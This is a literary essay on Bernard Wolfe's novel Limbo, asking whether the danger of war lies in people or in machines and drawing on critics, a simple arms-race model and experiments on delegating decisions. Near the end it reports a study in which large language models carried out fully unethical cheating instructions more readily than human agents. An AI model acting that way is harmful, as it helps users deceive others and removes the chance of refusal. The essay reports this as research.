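Wolfe's argument is better without that idea, which is the kind of excuse he set out to attack. Martine mocks people who say EMSIAC "made" them slaves. A man who says his mother made him violent, or that a woman made him rape her, is making the same excuse, but Wolfe doesn't treat it as one. The false alibi Martine gave Helder involves no machine, yet it is one of Wolfe's best examples of evasion.

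### Hyphen or circuit

Hayles also argues that the hyphen is the wrong image for what Immob has done to people, because a hyphen joins two things without changing either, while a change to one part of a circuit alters the others. Wiener's cybernetics deals with circuits in which the result of one action guides the next. A man reaching for a cup, for example, sees that his hand has strayed and corrects it. If he has an artificial arm, the arm becomes part of the circuit, and as he learns what it can do, he thinks and plans differently.

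The Pro-pros deny that this has happened to them, because they can take the limbs off. In *Postcards from the Posthuman Solar System*, Bukatman (1991) quotes one of their lecturers celebrating "the Hyphen between machine and man". Hayles argues that the sockets are nonetheless permanent, and that the economy and the social order now depend on the limbs. When Martine deserted, he could free himself from EMSIAC by ripping out its cables, but in 1990 he has nothing similar to rip out.

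Hayles thinks that Wolfe half saw this and drew back. Martine's first notebook ends with an enormous "NO" and his second with a "YES", and his mother's maiden name was Noyes, which he reads as "No-yes". He wants to affirm both halves of human nature, but with a line between them. Hayles sees men and women as a circuit too, in which each makes the other what they are, so it is pointless to ask which started the trouble.

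Her criticism is convincing about the artificial limbs but less fair to Martine's original idea, which concerned traits inside one brain. He found that he could not remove aggression without also removing desire, so he hardly thought of them as separate parts joined together. The lecturer who puts the hyphen between a man and his machine belongs to the movement Wolfe is satirising.

The circuit also makes it harder to say who is responsible. Hayles writes that control in such a system does not sit in any one place. Martine would recognise that this gives people an excuse, because each person can say that control was somewhere else. Years of living with artificial arms may well have changed what the Eastern athletes were willing to do. But engineers decided that the new arm should end in a gun, Vishinu gave the signal, and the athletes fired.

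## Whether the danger lies in people or in machines

Both EMSIACs had been out of operation for years by 1990, yet the two countries still went to war, and the athletes fired without orders from a computer. This is Wolfe's best reason for tracing the danger to people.

Martine suspects as much early in the novel. In a passage that Ryder uses as his epigraph, Martine thinks back over everyone he knew and cared about and decides that they were "little EMSIACs, little war-makers, little robot brains". He thinks the big EMSIAC only combined their private quarrels into "a hell of a big war". He includes himself, and his evidence is his life with his first wife, Irene.

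Martine combines two accusations here. A war-maker picks fights, while someone with a robot brain follows instructions, and a war needs far more of the second than the first. Babyface could have bombed cities without ever quarrelling with anyone. A bad marriage is therefore weak evidence about war, and "robot brains" is the more useful half of the insult.

When Helder confesses at the end of the book, Martine concludes that "Helder had become EMSIAC". Helder rose to power on a notebook he had read as a complaint against the computer. Yet his conduct suggests that a man can do the computer's old job, since he was preparing for war against a single opponent throughout and struck back as promptly as the computer would have.

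The second war shows that people can fight without a war computer, but not that technology doesn't matter. Although the computers were gone, the weapons remained, and engineers had since added atomic-powered limbs.

Martine's island offers a better comparison because it has hardly any technology. According to The Spectator, the rough characters among the islanders eat hemp and rape or club their neighbours, but they could not destroy both coasts of a continent with clubs. People in all of Wolfe's settings are violent, and the number they kill depends on their equipment. Wolfe invented all these cases, so they are evidence only of what his story implies.

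### What the machines add

Martine also thinks that machines change the people who live among them. Bukatman quotes his remark that machines had outgrown people, who were so intimidated that they could think only "in mechanical terms". If he is right, some people think like robots because of the machines around them.

The same development delights an Immob lecturer, who calls the machine "eternally the brain's dream of fulfillment". He says EMSIAC is perfect because it is pure brain, with "no arms and legs, just lines of communication and feedbacks". In his view, a man who has his limbs cut off is therefore improving himself on the computer's model. He forgets that EMSIAC, which had no limbs, directed the worst war in history.

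He also describes the robot brain as the human brain's "projected vision". People first imagined a perfect reasoner, then built something like it and began cutting themselves to match. The wish was human, but a working computer is much easier to copy than a daydream, and engineers had supplied one. Martine sees the result when he visits a factory and watches artificial legs go by on a conveyor among refrigerators and typewriters. In a passage that Figureable quotes, he says the legs are for genuflecting "before the machines that make legs".

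Bukatman sees the danger mainly in management. He compares Wolfe with the French writer Georges Bataille, who treated self-mutilation as a form of madness in which reason breaks down. In *Limbo*, self-mutilation is part of a rational system, with ranks and a supply of spare parts. Martine wrote his notebook against the war machine, but the postwar authorities turned it into a way of running a country. Bukatman thinks Wolfe's great insight is that a technocratic society can absorb even the doctrines that seem most hostile to it.

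This reading explains why Martine's protest did so little good, which neither human aggression nor the computer explains. Still, a system of management consists of people, and this one needed Helder's ambition and a public willing to be organised. Bukatman adds that by 1991 technology had become more common but less centralised than in the novel. A society could then have the habits Wolfe feared without any one EMSIAC to blame.

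Wolfe always thought machines could do harm, and he grew angrier about them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes his 1972 afterword to two stories, one of them a protest against the Vietnam War, as extremely hostile to science. He was also hostile to science fiction, which he regarded as science's handmaiden. However, he wrote the afterword twenty years after *Limbo*, and he may not have felt so strongly in 1952.

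The cases in the novel best support a middle position, in which the drive to violence is human and machines pool it, enlarge it and provide an excuse for it. EMSIAC pools people's efforts by giving thousands of strangers a common plan. Violence grows partly because of bombs and partly because of the way a program works. Ryder cites the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who says that programming an autonomous weapon involves a "decision about the decision", because a value chosen once governs every case that follows. One mistake by a careless designer can therefore recur in every order the machine prints, whereas a careless general has to make each mistake separately. Because the designer made his choice years earlier in an office, the people carrying out the orders can easily feel that nobody chose anything.

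On this view, neither people nor machines alone are dangerous enough to produce the wars in *Limbo*. Ambition, resentment and a habit of obedience would be enough on the human side, even without masochism.

### No, yes and the joke

If people carry the trouble with them, smashing the computers will not end it, and the islanders and Immob have both failed to cut it out of the body. Wolfe's alternative is for people to admit they have it. Carolyn Geduld, in a book on Wolfe that Ryder quotes, reads *Limbo* as a novel about ambivalence, or having opposite feelings about the same thing. She thinks the novel's world is sick because of "society's neurotic denial of ambivalence". Helder, for example, had told everyone, including himself, that he was a man of peace, so he had no reason to watch himself.

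Martine's two notebooks sum up the remedy. He ends the first by refusing the steamroller with a "NO" and the second, as Hayles explains, by accepting both sides of human nature with a "YES". He needs both words because a man who only accepts his own aggression can excuse anything as human nature, while one who only refuses it may end up as a voluntary amputee lying in a basket.

Saying no also takes some aggression. Martine escaped the war by stealing a plane and smashing a printer, which a patient who had just undergone Mandunga would be unlikely to do. The Spectator's reviewer noticed this in 1953, writing that Wolfe had "no panaceas to offer" beyond the recognition that people are double, but that he left room for the rightfully angry man who can shout "Bah!"

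Refusing orders is a less reliable remedy than Martine's escape suggests. Ryder discusses a soldier who will not shoot an enemy he has caught off guard, because he would feel like an assassin. Ryder points out that this seemingly humane decision may leave the enemy alive to kill somebody else. He also discusses Alexander Blackman, a British marine who shot a wounded Taliban fighter in Afghanistan in 2011. A court convicted Blackman of murder, a verdict later reduced to manslaughter on grounds of diminished responsibility. Ryder thinks the authorities would have preferred Blackman to behave like a robot. In this case they would have been right, since a marine who mechanically followed the rule against killing the wounded would have spared the fighter.

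The last part of the remedy, which Martine's son Rambo announces on the island, is that people must learn to understand jokes. Laz observes that Immob began as a joke and produced a world where nobody can take one. To understand Martine's proposal for voluntary amputation, a reader has to notice both what he says and that he means something else. Helder could manage only one meaning at a time. Someone who can keep two opposed meanings in mind may find it easier to admit to two opposed feelings, which is presumably why Wolfe cared so much about jokes. The amputation joke is also aimed at the reader's self-pity, which takes some honesty to laugh at.

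But plenty of people in Wolfe's fiction understand irony and do harm anyway. Vishinu mockingly turns the Strip's reasoning against it, and then has its officials shot. Ellsom, in "Self Portrait", jokes bitterly about the war computer while he helps build it. A sense of humour may even help people stay in jobs they despise.

Wolfe offers no rule or device as a substitute for judgment, and on his view none would work. People can obey any rule as unthinkingly as the soldiers obeyed EMSIAC, including a rule that tells them to think for themselves. Helder turned a satire on obedience into a programme, and he might have misused a "YES" too. Hayles notes that Martine destroys the second notebook, which seems sensible given that risk. Rules can still be useful. A treaty to share columbium would have removed one reason for the war, even though it would not have made anyone in the novel wiser.

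### Arms races without masochists

That treaty points to a serious objection to Wolfe. *Embodying the Arms Race* (Seed, 1999) relates the novel, in which weapons are attached to people's bodies, to the Cold War. But an arms race does not require anyone to want to suffer, or even to want a war.

Suppose two governments each value mutual disarmament at 3, being the only one armed at 2, both being armed at 1, and being the only one disarmed at 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other side is arming. Disarming is then worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, and arming is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Arming is better whenever *p* is greater than one half. So two governments that both prefer mutual disarmament will arm if each thinks the other probably will, and each will then find its suspicion confirmed.

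Vishinu's behaviour suggests the best reply, which is that we cannot predict from fear alone how a government will read doubtful evidence about its rival. He attacks just after his athletes have won every event, when his country has less to fear from the Strip than ever before. In Hayles's account, his people are tired of the Strip's smugness and want to prove that they are not second-rate colonials. Injured pride can affect the calculation, because a government that collects injustices, as Bergler's patients did, will take an ordinary shortage of metal as a deliberate insult and set *p* too high.

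This is a good argument for paying attention to psychology, but it does not establish masochism. People who resent contempt do not usually secretly enjoy it. Vishinu may have calculated that he should strike while his engineers were ahead. Helder's stockpile was hypocritical, but it is what one would expect from a man who preached disarmament and feared the other side did not mean it.

### Who is complicit

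A second objection is moral. If everyone is a little EMSIAC, then the people who were bombed helped to cause the bombing, and that claim is unjust to the many who had no say in it. Wolfe's treatment of rape, which Hayles criticises, shows how ugly this reasoning can become, because he again supposes that the victim must have asked for it.

The best defence of Martine is that he accuses himself too, adding "including himself" in brackets, which makes the accusation fairer. He is thinking about the people he was close to, and the only household he offers as evidence is his own. He also had good reason to accuse himself, since he had spent the war mending soldiers so that they could be used again. If the passage is read as a confession, it does not require anyone else to be guilty.

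Martine extends his confession to everyone when he writes about "man" in the notebook, and Ryder follows him in describing every member of the community as complicit. But a person can confess only for himself. To judge anyone else, we would have to ask what that person knew, what he could have done, and what he would have suffered for doing it. By that standard, Helder is guilty of a great deal and Babyface of rather less, though still of something terrible. A child in a bombed city is guilty of nothing. This standard is consistent with Wolfe's claim about escaping responsibility, which applies only to people who had some responsibility to escape, but not with the claim that all victims secretly want to be victims.

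### Experiments on delegation

In "Shifting the Blame" (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people hand over decisions to avoid blame. They put players in groups of four. One player could choose an equal split of five points each, or an unfair split that gave him and a second player nine points each and the other two one each. He could also leave the choice to the second player. The two who stood to lose could then pay to punish the others.

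When the second player picked the unfair split, the losers mostly punished him and punished the player who had given him the choice only lightly. Players also delegated much more often when punishment was possible. So delegation shifted blame, and people delegated partly to avoid it.

The delegate in that experiment was a human, whom the losers could hurt. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied delegation to machines in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Their participants could make money by cheating, for instance by misreporting the roll of a die. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others gave a machine explicit rules, chose its training data, or set it a goal by telling it how far to put profit ahead of honesty. According to Scientific American, about 5 per cent of participants were dishonest when they reported their own rolls, compared with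 88 per cent when they set the machine a goal.

A participant who sets a goal can ask for profit and let the software produce the false numbers, without writing one down or telling the machine to. Psychologists call this separation from one's own act moral distance. It differs slightly from what Bartling and Fischbacher measured, because their players were avoiding other people's anger, whereas someone who cheats through a machine may mainly want to keep thinking of himself as honest. The soldiers in *Limbo* could use EMSIAC for both purposes.

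The study's preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that requests to cheat rose in the same way whether participants had chosen to delegate or had been required to. Those who had no choice had not sought out a machine to use as cover, but they used it that way once they had it. The temptation was the same throughout, and whether a group was mostly honest or mostly dishonest depended on how people gave their instructions. This is good evidence for the middle position, but it gives less support to Wolfe's stronger idea that people build such machines in order to have an excuse.

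Köbis and colleagues also had people give written instructions to human agents and to large language models. People did not always ask the machines for more cheating than they asked of other people, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Some of the human agents refused, as Martine did. Replacing them with software removes that chance of refusal, even if the people giving the orders are no worse than before. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task made the machines comply less often but usually did not stop them altogether, so Wolfe was right that a rule would not be enough.

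None of this is evidence of masochism. The participants who cheated stood to gain money, whereas Bergler's patients arranged to lose. In the blame experiment, a player who unconsciously wanted punishment could easily have got it by choosing the unfair split himself. Instead, players delegated more when they faced possible punishment. A follower of Bergler could reply that the wish is hidden and comes out elsewhere, but then the experiments would not support his view either.

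To support Wolfe's explanation, researchers would need to find people who choose a machine that leaves them worse off, even though it doesn't save them effort or protect them from blame, and who then complain about what it did to them. These people would also need to choose the machine again once they knew its effects, because they might simply have misjudged them the first time.
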